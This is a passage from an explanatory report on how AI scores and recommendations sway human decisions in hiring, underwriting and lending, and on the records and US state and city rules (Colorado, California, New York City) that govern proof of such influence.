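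Because participants had to choose three people, they usually ended up favouring one group. The table compares how often the AI favoured white candidates with how often the participants did, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| Recommendations | High-status jobs: AI | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: AI | Low-status jobs: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
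| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, favouring white candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Severe, favouring white candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Moderate, favouring non-white candidates | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, favouring non-white candidates | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

When the AI's recommendations were severely biased, people agreed with them 85% to 91% of the time, but about half would have favoured the same side without any advice. For high-status jobs, severely biased recommendations for white candidates raised the share of choices favouring those candidates from 49% to 90%. The recommendations therefore changed at least 41 of every 100 choices, or at least four-fifths of those that would have gone against the AI.

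The evidence is weaker for moderately biased AI. Participants' rates didn't differ significantly from the AI's, but in low-status jobs some of these rates also didn't differ significantly from those with no advice or neutral advice.

Because the résumés were equal, participants had no good reason to prefer one qualified candidate over another, and the AI's recommendation could act as a tiebreaker. The experiment shows how easily a biased model can determine choices between similar candidates, but not that people would follow the same model in rejecting someone who was clearly better.

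The study's design and exclusions also call for caution. The round without AI always came first, so practice could account for part of the difference from later rounds, though the neutral rounds provide a second comparison. The researchers dropped the 15% of the original 2,300 rounds in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, and dropped more because of an error in the recommendations, leaving 1,526.

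### What reduced the effect

Half of the participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates, and the others took it afterwards. The test uses reaction times to measure how closely someone associates racial groups with high or low status. Some employers use similar tests in bias training. The University of Washington announced that bias "dropped 13%" when participants took the test first.

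Among people who took the test first, the preference for Black or Hispanic candidates in high-status jobs was about 13% higher, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The significant overall pattern linked task order to job status across all kinds of recommendation, so it doesn't establish that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

Participants who thought poorly of the recommendations weren't reliably protected from their influence either. Among those who said the recommendations had not been important to them, choices moved by only 4% on average when severe bias matched the stereotype of white people in high-status jobs and others in low-status ones, but by 49% when it ran against it. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people resist bias more when it is obvious. These results make a recruiter's statement that she ignored the AI poor evidence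 that she did.

### Evidence of automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. The Washington experiment doesn't test this directly, because nothing in the four qualified résumés contradicted the AI. A clearer test is to give people advice that is wrong in a way they could notice.

In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) varied the recommendations that reviewers saw, using older language models. Online workers read eight real biographies and picked the four people who belonged to a given profession. Some got no help, and others saw recommendations from one of two trained models or from a program that picked at random.

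Random recommendations had little effect. For surgeons, people found 61% of the right biographies with or without them. For attorneys, the share fell from 60% to 57%, about a third of the way to the random program's 51%. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea that people blindly followed the recommendations, because even people who followed every random pick would have lost only about ten percentage points.

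People also followed two models to different degrees, though the models were about equally good. When picking out teachers, people found 53% of them unaided, 61% with the first model and 74% with the second. On their own, the first model found 86% and the second 87%. The screens looked the same and showed no explanations, so an employer can't assume that its recruiters will treat a new model as they treated the old one.

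In *How Do Human and AI Gender Bias Interact in Hiring Decisions?*, Getahun, Shank and colleagues (2025) altered the AI's scores for candidates for a leadership job in electrical engineering. Participants rated candidates as more competent and likeable when the scores were raised, and less so when they were lowered. High scores helped men more than women. The effect on likeability suggests that an AI score may have shaped a recruiter's note that a candidate "came across well," even if the note looks like her own impression.

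Other experiments have found much smaller effects. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. Lee and colleagues cite a study by Sele and Chugunova in which people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to intervene when its recommendations were least accurate. A low override rate would be harmless if reviewers caught the worst errors, but this study suggests they may not.

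### Insurance underwriters and loan officers

There appears to be no published field experiment in which insurance underwriters saw a model's score on only a random subset of applications. In one of the nearest studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Customer Acquisition in Retail Financial Services*, Liu (2024) analysed a randomised experiment at a Chinese insurance agency, but the experiment gave sales agents estimates of who might want to buy cover. In another, *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022) studied the staggered introduction of a recommendation system for physicians who decide whether workers' compensation insurance in Chile should cover a medical visit. This amounts to a natural experiment, and the decisions concerned claims rather than new policies.

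In *The underwriter and the models*, Armstrong, Weick and colleagues (2017) examined a reinsurer's records of how closely underwriters followed catastrophe models. Close agreement in such records can't show what the underwriters would have done without the models.

A small test would be hard to interpret because underwriters often price the same case very differently. *So, You Think You Can Underwrite?*, by Pui and Feddersen, reports a survey using realistic cases in which underwriters expected two of them pricing the same case to differ by 27%, but the difference was 79%. If one underwriter sees the bakery with a score of 410 and charges $9,000, and another sees it with a 600 and charges $6,000, ordinary disagreement could easily explain the gap. The insurer needs many files and many underwriters, and each underwriter should see a mix of high and low scores.

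Pui and Feddersen also warn that a model can influence a reviewer through a colleague. An underwriter often adjusts the model's output and then refers the case to someone more senior, whose view of it is shaped by the adjusted figure. Hiding the score from the senior underwriter therefore does little to remove the model's influence if the adjusted premium stays in the file.

The closest randomised evidence comes from lending, although judging whether a borrower will repay differs from judging the risk of a fire. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment with loan evaluators. In an interview for Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explained that the researchers varied whether evaluators could see the main factors behind the algorithm's recommendation. Seeing the factors didn't substantially raise how often evaluators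 disagreed with the algorithm, but it changed which recommendations they rejected, because they could spot cases where the factors seemed inconsistent. A lender that tracked only its override rate would have missed most of this effect.

*Rise of the Machines*, a randomized experiment in car lending, compared loans underwritten by an algorithm with loans underwritten by people. That design can show which process earns more, but it doesn't measure how much a loan officer relies on a score she sees.

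### Do volunteers behave like professionals?

Volunteers probably follow a model more than professional reviewers do, because they have no stake in the job they are filling, have no experience of what it requires, and can't phone a referee. In six experiments, Logg, Minson and Moore found that lay people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did.

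The admissions officers fit this pattern, but their university also told them to treat the score as a rough guide to where to focus their attention, and they never received a recommended decision. That instruction may explain their independence as much as their expertise does.

Lee and colleagues cite research by Stevenson and Doleac in which judges in Virginia followed risk scores, giving longer sentences to people with higher scores, although they used the scores less over time. Wilson and colleagues also found no sign that previous hiring experience changed how participants responded, though most had little of it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with recruiters, Dell'Acqua found that those given a low-quality AI learned to work with it better, and that this effect came from the more experienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua attributes this to people making less effort when the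 AI is good, which experience doesn't necessarily prevent.

Working conditions can also make professionals rely on the tool more than volunteers do. The Washington participants had nearly a minute for each résumé and finished in about 25 minutes. A recruiter with an hour to review 400 applications has nine seconds for each, and may have watched the tool perform well for months.

The Washington figures are therefore best read as showing what can happen when candidates look alike and time is short. An employer can't assume the 90% figure applies to its own recruiters, but it can test them. Near-total influence is easy to detect. If recruiters invite 95% of recommended candidates when they see the tool's recommendation, and would invite 60% of the same people without seeing it, about 20 recommended candidates in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference.

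## Why organisations often cannot answer, and what records they need

An employer can test its recruiters from now on, but it can't rerun past decisions, so explaining those depends on whatever records its software and staff kept. Charlotte Burrows, former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, warns that automated systems can reject qualified people for reasons that nobody, including the employer, can adequately explain (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*). Often this is because nobody recorded a fact that would have been easy to record at the time.

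### Five gaps in the records

A system may store a score without recording whether the underwriter opened the page that displayed it. The score may have determined her decision to decline the bakery if she looked at it first, but it had no direct influence on her if she didn't. The file contains "410, declined" in both cases, so an insurer with a year of such files can't tell which underwriters copy the model and which never see its scores.

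An update can also erase the score the underwriter saw. Suppose she declined the bakery in March, when it scored 410 and the system recommended declining anything below 450. In June the insurer installs a new version that rescores every stored application, and the bakery's file now shows 480. Because the file no longer contains the March output, anyone who reads it in September finds a recommendation to accept next to a decision to decline, and counts an override even though the underwriter agreed with the system.

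Reasons are less useful when people write them late. An underwriter who declines ten applications on Tuesday and fills in the reasons on Friday will probably write whatever best supports each decision, and she can draw on the model's explanation to do so. If she writes "two fires in three years", she may have noticed the fires on first reading, or found them while looking for something to justify the score of 410. It is hard to tell which, because nobody recorded what she thought before she saw the score.

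Sometimes the facts exist but the vendor has them. Most employers with automated hiring tools lease them from the companies that train and maintain the models, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's hiring law. Typically neither the employer nor an auditor it hires can directly access the vendor's training data or the system's inner workings. The haulage firm might see only that its tool left a driver off the list, while the vendor's log records the misread employment dates. A firm can ask the vendor to include access to those logs in the contract, which is easier before it signs.

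General chatbots widen this gap in employers' records. Surati and colleagues interviewed 22 recruiters, 14 of whom used ChatGPT. If a recruiter pastes a résumé into it and asks for a percentage match, the answer usually won't reach the employer's own records unless she copies it there.

If an employer deletes the records of applicants its model screened out, the remaining records overstate the share of rejections made by people. Suppose a model removes 800 of 1,000 applicants, and a recruiter reads the other 200, hires ten and rejects 190. Without the 800 deleted records, it looks as if a person made every rejection, when people made only 19% of them (190 of 990).

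These gaps can arise without bad intent. An employer may delete rejected applicants' records to avoid holding personal data for longer than the law requires, and an engineer may overwrite old scores because an underwriter working on a live case needs only the latest one.

### Why asking staff doesn't settle it

When asked, reviewers can usually say what they were allowed to do, but they are much less reliable about what changed their minds. In the University of Washington experiment, even participants who called the AI's recommendations unimportant sometimes shifted their choices heavily towards them.

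Surati and colleagues found a similar mismatch among working recruiters. In video interviews of about an hour, they asked each of 22 participants to reconstruct a recent hire. One director of recruitment said that "we don't use AI to make any, like, real decisions", but his team has Gemini write its interview questions and scoring guides. He said the team once used an AI-written guide without checking it. The seventh item did not belong there, and because nobody noticed, the team ranked candidates inappropriately. If asked who scored the candidates, those recruiters could truthfully have said that they did, without mentioning that AI wrote the scoring guide.

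Surati and colleagues call generative AI an "invisible architect" because it helps set criteria and select information before anyone thinks a decision has begun. One recruiter described her screening tool as "basically like a filter" and saw no need to double-check the candidates it removed.

The influence can also be for the better. One chief executive was reluctant to hire an applicant because someone on her team already knew the applicant. She changed her mind after ChatGPT shortlisted the applicant and the applicant did well on a take-home assessment. A personnel file that mentioned only the assessment would omit ChatGPT's influence on the decision.

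Three participants withheld details because of company policy, and recruiters who wanted to sound responsible may have played down how much they relied on AI. If so, AI had more influence than the interviews suggest, but the interviews can't show how many decisions would have been different without it.

Underwriters may know that the model prevailed even when the file does not show it. For his master's thesis, *The Cognitive and Emotional Reactions of Commercial Casualty Insurance Underwriters*, Larzelere (2021) surveyed people who insure businesses against claims for harm to others. A veteran underwriter himself, he emailed an online questionnaire to 77 of his professional contacts. Forty-seven replied, and he excluded one who worked in property insurance. Of the remaining 46, 28 used tools based on predictive models. The thesis dates the replies to January and February 2019, so they do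 not cover language models.

Of those 28 underwriters, 24 had used a model's result although they disagreed with it. According to the thesis's abstract, underwriters "often" did this, but the questionnaire covered only whether they had ever done it, so the 24 could include people who had done it just once.

Ten of them always had the authority to depart from the model, 17 sometimes did, and only one never did. Their reasons for following the model included guidelines that required them to and a lack of confidence in their own view. One wrote, "I didn't have strong enough data to support an override." Sixteen of the 24 said the experience frustrated them.

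Seven of the 28 chose an answer that said, in effect, that they now do less underwriting on each case because they will have to follow the model anyway. Thirteen said they worked as before, and eight gave their own answers. The chosen wording combines a change in effort with a reason for it, so someone who agreed with only half of it had no good option. Still, the result points to a problem for attribution. An underwriter who expects to have to follow the model has little reason to phone the bakery and learn about its new extinguishing system, and without that call she has no grounds for an override.

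Larzelere says he began the project because he resented his own employer's scoring tool, and his contacts may share his outlook, so the percentages can't represent underwriters in general. The survey is better evidence that an underwriter's recorded agreement can hide disagreement, even when she had the authority to object.

### The incentive not to know

An organisation may also be better off not knowing the answer. New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to publish a yearly independent bias audit of certain automated hiring tools and to notify applicants. The duty applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human discretion. That depends largely on how much weight the employer gives the output, which employers judge for themselves. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers with identical software can have different duties because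 they describe their internal processes differently.

Measuring a tool's influence might therefore show an employer that it owes the public an audit. Without that measurement, the employer can sincerely say that the score is only one factor among several.

For the 2024 study, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, spending up to half an hour on each as a job seeker might. After checking their findings and writing to the employers, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

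It would be wrong to conclude that the other 373 employers broke the law. The researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider can't tell whether an employer that published nothing had anything to publish. Many innocent explanations are possible:

- The employer may use no such tool, or give its output too little weight for the law to apply.
- It may still have been looking for an auditor, since the industry was new.
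- It may notify people only after they apply, and the students didn't submit applications.
- It may have posted the documents where the students couldn't find them.

Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that the law had led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement. One employer in the Cornell study said it used such tools elsewhere but not for New York jobs.

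Some evidence also suggests that employers publish mainly good results, though it doesn't prove it. The published audits compared how often a tool selected or favourably scored different groups. US practice treats a ratio below 0.8 between two groups as a warning sign of discrimination, and only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below it. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several also had clients who had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

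Organisations also have a financial incentive not to publish audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $1,500 a day for one violation, or $547,500 a year, and notes that a discrimination case can cost much more. A published audit with bad numbers could help someone bring such a case. The study connects this incentive to earlier work on "deliberate ignorance", in which organisations avoid or obstruct research that might expose them to legal risk.

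More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick et al., 2025) found 44 public reports covering 116 bias audits by early November 2024. The share of covered tools that were audited is still unknown, because nobody knows how many tools the law covers.

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, then examined how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025, and in December 2025 called the enforcement "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, whereas the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors also phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, but 75% of the calls never reached the department, and one caller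 was told to complain to the employer.

Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies had already published an audit. The comparison therefore shows that published audits may be defective and that the department's checks missed problems, but it can't show how many employers without a published audit should have had one. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations and part of another, but declined to look into why it received so few complaints.

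Employers may soon find it riskier not to know how they use automated hiring tools. The department has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools now. An inventory would show which tools an employer has, but not how much they influence its decisions.

### A minimum record for each decision

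The table shows a completed entry for the bakery, dated 14 September 2026. The insurer asks the underwriter for her own judgement before its software displays the score.

| Field | Completed entry | What an analyst can measure with it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 2.3, in use since May 4; recommends declining below 450 | Whether decisions changed when the model did |
| Inputs | Application form; fryer: yes; fires in three years: 2; location: good | Whether the software misread a fact, and what score the correct fact would give |
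| Output | 410, "Decline" | Agreement and override rates, and any jump at the cut-off |
| Time shown | 10:20 | Whether she saw the output before judging the case |
| Material opened | Form and fire reports; fire reports again after 10:20; photographs not opened | Whether she could have noticed a particular mistake |
| Time spent | 14 minutes before the score; 32 minutes after, including a 12-minute call | How many reviews were too short for reading the file |
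| Provisional judgement | 10:19: accept at the standard premium of $6,000 | How often, and how far, reviewers move after seeing the output |
| Final decision | 10:52: accept at $6,900 | What the insurer did, for comparison with the output and her first judgement |
| Reason for override | Owner sent invoice for extinguishing system fitted over the fryer; form doesn't ask about this | How many overrides rest on facts the model lacked |
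| Reviewer's authority | May accept despite "Decline"; may vary the standard premium by up to 15% | Whether she was free to depart from the model |

The entry shows that the underwriter had provisionally accepted the bakery before she saw the model's score, and that she then added $900 to the premium. Without the provisional judgement, she would appear simply to have overruled the model. She heard good news on the phone call, so the increase more likely came from the score, or from the second look at the fire reports that followed it, but one entry isn't enough to tell which. She also used her full 15%, so she may have wanted to charge more.

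The authority field matters because authority can change while the software looks the same. Larzelere's former employer graded each business from A to D. At first, underwriters could treat the grade as advice, but the insurer later allowed no exceptions. A file that recorded only the grade and the underwriter's approval would look the same in both periods, even though underwriters could overrule the grade only in the first.

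Each application needs an entry, including those that no person saw. For the 800 applicants the model removed, the reviewer's fields would be blank, and an analyst could count the blanks. For a ranked list or a generated summary, the output field has to hold exactly what the recruiter saw.

Some decisions that affect applicants are made before any applicant has an entry in the records. The faulty scoring guide applied to a whole vacancy, so the employer needs a short record for each vacancy that identifies who or what wrote the criteria, which version the recruiters used, and who checked it. TechTarget likewise recommends starting the audit trail with the purchase and configuration of a tool, including its scoring settings.

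Software can fill in most of the fields automatically, but most of those show only whether the model could have influenced the reviewer. If an organisation can ask its reviewers to record just one extra thing, it should be their provisional judgement, because that is the hardest to reconstruct later. A random sample of cases is enough to estimate the model's influence across many cases, though it will miss most of the individual cases that someone later disputes. If recording a provisional judgement takes a minute, doing so for 20,000 applications takes about 333 hours of staff time, while doing so for a random tenth takes about 33.

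### What the record costs

A log of which files a recruiter opened, and for how long, is also a minute-by-minute record of her work. Burrows mentions workers whose performance is now managed and judged by "bossware", and a manager could easily use this log the same way. The employer can reduce the risk by giving managers only team averages and restricting individual entries to people investigating a disputed decision. It still has to keep the individual entries, because averages don't explain why one driver was rejected.

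Applicants lose some privacy as well. Transcripts, summaries and scores add to the personal data an employer holds about people it never hired, which someone could leak or misuse. TechTarget suggests that human resources, IT, security and legal staff agree on access and retention before they deploy a tool. One compromise is to delete a rejected applicant's name and résumé once the required retention period ends, but keep the score, model version and outcome. The employer could still count how many people the model removed, but it couldn't check whether the software had misread anyone's dates.

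Good records also create legal exposure. If a recruiter approved twenty names with one click and opened no files, the rejected driver's lawyer can use the log to prove it. DLA Piper suggests that employers consider a "privileged review" of their bias audits, conducted with outside lawyers so that the advice can stay confidential. Privilege generally protects communications with the lawyer but not the underlying business records, so it is unlikely to keep a log confidential. But without a log, an employer can't prove that a careful review took place.

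A decision log can itself increase the model's influence. If an underwriter must give a reason when she overrides the model but not when she agrees with it, agreeing is quicker, and she may agree more often on busy days. The insurer can reduce this effect by also requiring reasons for a random sample of agreements.

Reviewers may also change their behaviour to look good in the log. *Null Compliance* cites a long-standing observation that measurements become less reliable the more people use them to make decisions. If an employer requires at least two minutes per résumé, a recruiter can open one and check her email. If it praises reviewers for independence, she can enter a provisional judgement that she expects the model to contradict. Both tactics would make the records look better without improving the review.

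Organisations can test whether reviewers read the files by mixing a few invented applications with planted mistakes into each month's work. This check is harder to fake than a log entry. For example, the software might misstate an invented driver's employment dates when his résumé gives them correctly. A recruiter who reads the file will sometimes notice the error, while one who opens it only to create a log entry almost never will.

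## United States rules on when a model has influenced a decision

Decision logs can become legal evidence, and what an employer must prove with them depends on where it hires. Colorado's law applies when a model's output influenced the decision, California's when no person was properly involved, and New York City's when the output carried enough weight. An employer can therefore owe an applicant an explanation in one place and nothing in another for the same rejection. Insurers are mostly subject to separate rules when they sell insurance.

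### What Colorado means by material influence

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* became law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027. It covers "consequential decisions" about people in areas such as employment, lending, housing and insurance. An organisation has duties under the act only if it uses automated decision-making technology to *materially influence* one of these decisions.

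An output materially influences a decision if it is a "non-de minimis factor" in the decision, meaning more than a trivial one, and it affects the outcome. The act's examples of how an output can affect the outcome include limiting the options, ranking, scoring and recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count.

If affecting the outcome means changing it, the second part is a but-for test, and a score doesn't qualify when the recruiter would have rejected the applicant anyway. But the act lists scoring and ranking as ways of affecting an outcome, which suggests that an output can qualify by shaping how the employer decided, even if it didn't change the result.

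The act doesn't cover a model that selects who sees a job advert, because advertising is not a consequential decision. It also doesn't cover a tool used solely to summarize or organize information for human review. If a generated summary left out an applicant's two years of running a shop, the omission could lead an employer to reject her without counting as material influence. A summary that described her as unreliable might count, because rules proposed in August 2026 treated any "characterization" by the software as an inference.

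### The proposed standards and the adopted rule

The act lets Colorado's Attorney General clarify what material influence means. In August, the Attorney General's Department of Law offered two standards for comment in its *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). Under Standard 1, a factor was *de minimis* (too minor to count) only if its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". Under Standard 2, it was *de minimis* if it was not a substantial factor, and it could fall short of substantial when other information played a significantly larger role. A score that mattered somewhat, but much less than the interview, would therefore count under Standard 1 but might not under Standard 2.

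Both standards also contained a *presumption*, a conclusion that holds in law unless someone produces evidence against it. The department chose Standard 2 for its revised draft in October, then adopted a final version on November 19. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), a newsletter for recruiters, quotes the main parts of the adopted text.

| | August, Standard 1 | August, Standard 2 | Adopted in November |
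|---|---|---|---|
| When the presumption arises | The decision-maker saw the output, or it screened what she saw, and her decision matches it | The same | The employer reviewed the output before or during the decision |
| Evidence against it | For example, she recorded her own judgement first, never viewed the output, decided differently, or applied a documented cut-off consistently | She independently reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and the knowledge to decide on it | She independently reviewed substantial other information, and had enough time, authority and expertise; or the decision departed from the output |

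Standard 1 focused on the model's influence, and Standard 2 on whether the reviewer did a proper job. Suppose a recruiter reads an application and plans to invite the applicant. She then sees a low score, looks again at a short gap in his career, and rejects him. A record of her first judgement would show that the score changed her mind. She could still meet Standard 2, because she read the file, understood it, had the authority to decide, and can cite the gap as a reason. The privacy-law blog Byte Back (2026) also predicted that employers would find Standard 2 easier to satisfy.

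The November text mostly follows Standard 2 but also requires the reviewer to have had the time reasonably necessary for the review. This requirement could matter more than anything else on the list. An employer that gives a recruiter an hour to review 400 applications would struggle to argue that she had enough time.

In a hiring example in the adopted rules, a manager reviews every candidate's work samples, interviews them, and also looks at their AI scores. According to Staney, the rules still presume material influence, because the manager saw the scores while deciding. The employer can probably rebut that presumption if it has evidence of the manager's review. The employer cannot rebut it if the manager hires the first person on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

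*Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, by the law firm Fisher Phillips, said the presumption in the August draft would apply to most résumé-ranking and applicant-screening software. Employers who use it therefore need to be able to prove what their reviewers did, and a policy stating that a person makes the final decision doesn't prove that.

### Does agreement show influence?

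Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, wrote to the department on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The October draft still presumed influence when the decision matched the output, and the Chamber objected that this "conflates correlation with causation". A trained reviewer who independently reached the same conclusion as the tool would trigger the presumption. As the tool and the reviewer both improved, they would agree more often, and the employer would have to defend itself more often. The Chamber also argued that the presumption weakened the incentive to have people review decisions at all.

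The Chamber is right that agreement doesn't prove influence. In the earlier example of a randomised test, underwriters would have made most of the declines that matched the model's recommendation even if they hadn't seen it. If material influence means changing the outcome, a presumption based on agreement would have been wrong in those cases.

But a presumption mainly determines who has to produce the evidence. A rejected applicant can't find out whether the recruiter opened his résumé before or after seeing his score, but the employer can record it. Without the presumption, the Attorney General would have to prove influence in every case, and an employer that kept no records would be in the strongest position.

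The Chamber proposed replacing the agreement test with an assessment of the reviewer's authority, her understanding of the subject, and whether she independently reviewed the information. These factors show that she could have disagreed with the model, but not that the model had no influence on her judgement. Participants in the University of Washington experiment were free to disagree, yet most followed severely biased recommendations.

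By contrast, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, urged stronger rules in comments submitted with the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay. An EPIC lawyer also testified at the public hearing on October 26.

The adopted rules appear to have changed the part that the Chamber objected to. In the passages that Staney quotes, the presumption no longer depends on whether the decision agreed with the output, only on whether the employer reviewed the output. This addresses the complaint that the rules inferred causation from a match, but it broadens the presumption, which now also arises when a reviewer sees a score and decides the opposite.

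The employer can then use that disagreement as evidence that the model didn't influence the decision. This makes sense for most rejections, since a model that recommended inviting an applicant is unlikely to be why the recruiter rejected him. Disagreement is weaker evidence when the outcome has several parts. The underwriter in the example of a decision record accepted the bakery despite a "Decline", but raised its premium by $900 after seeing the score, so the model may still have influenced the premium.

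The rule can therefore give the wrong result in both directions. A careful recruiter who ignored the score but kept no records may be unable to rebut the presumption, and one who was swayed by the score may have a file that rebuts it easily. A judgement recorded before the recruiter sees the score would help to distinguish these cases. Standard 1 expressly listed such a record as evidence, and it should still help an employer show that its review was independent.

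### What a rejected applicant can find out

If a model materially influenced a rejection, the employer must send the applicant a notice within 30 days. The notice must describe the decision and the model's role in plain language, and explain how to get more information, including the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would have required the notice to also describe the role of any human reviewers. In its example, an employer tells an unsuccessful candidate that an automated score and the interviewers' scores had equal weight. If a score was a principal reason for the rejection, the employer would also have had to disclose it and identify the data behind it. A statement that the applicant didn't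 meet "internal standards" would have been too vague.

Two scores with equal weight can still differ in influence. Suppose the model gives two finalists 90 and 50, while the interviewers give them 70 and 78. With equal weights, the averages are 80 and 64, so the first finalist gets the job although the interviewers preferred the second. The model's choice won because its scores were 40 points apart and the interviewers' were only 8 apart. A notice that gave only the weights would be accurate but would mislead the second finalist about why she lost.

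The applicant can ask for instructions on correcting inaccurate personal data, but has no right to have a score or prediction corrected. The haulage firm's tool misread the driver's employment dates, so he could have the dates corrected, but he would have to ask for a *meaningful human review* to get a new decision.

The Colorado General Assembly defined this as a review by someone with the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must:

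- consider the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- have training in how to conduct the review;
- not default to the model's output;
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

The Chamber argued that the statute requires only a trained person with authority to override, and that the department's October draft went too far. That summary leaves out the requirements to consider primary evidence and not to default to the output. The haulage firm's recruiter had full authority, but her one-click approval would fail however much training she had.

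Under the adopted rules, the employer has 15 days to answer a request for more information. According to Staney, it has 10 days to confirm a request for human review and 45 days to complete the review, in which AI "may not assist". In the August draft, the file would have shown the reviewer a good deal about the model, and nothing prevented her from seeing the original score. Seeing the score may influence a second reviewer too, so an employer that wants a fresh judgement should show it to her last.

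The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". If an employer rejected 990 people and 5% of them asked for a 20-minute review, its staff would need about 17 hours. That seems manageable for a firm hiring ten people, though an applicant who wins a review may find that someone else has already taken the job.

For at least three years, employers must keep the records needed to show that they complied. These may include the model's version and change log, which would help an investigator who finds that an update has replaced an old score. Developers must also tell their customers about material updates and give them the information they need for rejection notices. A separate part of the act divides fault for discrimination between developers and employers.

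### Whether the Colorado rules are in force

As of early December 2026, the Colorado Attorney General had adopted the rules, but they were not yet final. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

*Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, sued in April 2026 over the 2024 law that this act replaced. Staney reports that a court order in that case has put enforcement of the act on hold until two weeks after the judge rules. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act's duties on notices, records and reviews. The act gives applicants no new right to sue, so for now an applicant who doesn't receive a notice can't use it to compel the employer to send one.

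The order doesn't change the start date, so an employer that ignores the act in January is taking a risk.

Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups at the October hearing asked for more time to comply and raised possible conflicts with existing laws. The Chamber quotes the department as replying that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while organisations adjusted, but points out that this statement doesn't bind the Attorney General. The act gives organisations 60 days to fix a violation if the Attorney General thinks a fix is possible, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This protection expires in 2030.

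### California's test of human involvement

California's new privacy regulations on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027, but they cover far fewer uses of a model. They apply only when the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that this means using an output to make a significant decision without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if she:

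- knows how to interpret and use the output;
- reviews and analyses the output and any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

These conditions overlap with Colorado's but function differently. In California, adequate human review takes a decision outside the regulations, so the employer owes no notice under them. An applicant in Colorado can ask for *meaningful human review* after the model has already influenced a rejection. Evidence of an earlier independent review may help a Colorado employer rebut the presumption, but having a reviewer doesn't by itself exempt the employer.

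CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, complained that Colorado's threshold was much lower than California's and asked for it to be raised. The gap is large. A model could change half of a recruiter's decisions and still fall outside California's regulations if she understood its scores, analysed them with the rest of the file and was free to disagree.

California's test still excludes reviewers who only approve what the model produces. The haulage firm's recruiter had authority, but she analysed neither the list nor any other information, so her click would not count as human involvement. To decide whether the regulations apply, an employer therefore needs evidence of what its reviewers do, as it does in Colorado. Littler's *California's Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations*, a law firm's guide, suggests that employers may need written policies and training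 for their reviewers.

When the regulations apply, they can require more than Colorado's act. Before using the technology, employers must tell people what role its output and any human will play in the decision. They must also generally let people either opt out or appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. In hiring, employers don't have to offer the opt-out if they use the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and it works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination.

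California's regulations cover only businesses that meet one of the thresholds in the state's privacy law, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million or handling the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Colorado's act has no minimum size and also applies to nonprofits. California's list of significant decisions includes hiring but not insurance, which Colorado's list includes.

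### New York City's test of weight

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software based on machine learning, statistics or similar methods that produces a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. The employer must use that output to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision-making. Under rules that the city adopted in 2023, an employer does this if it:

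- relies on the output alone, without considering other factors;
- gives the output more weight than any other single criterion;
- uses the output to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

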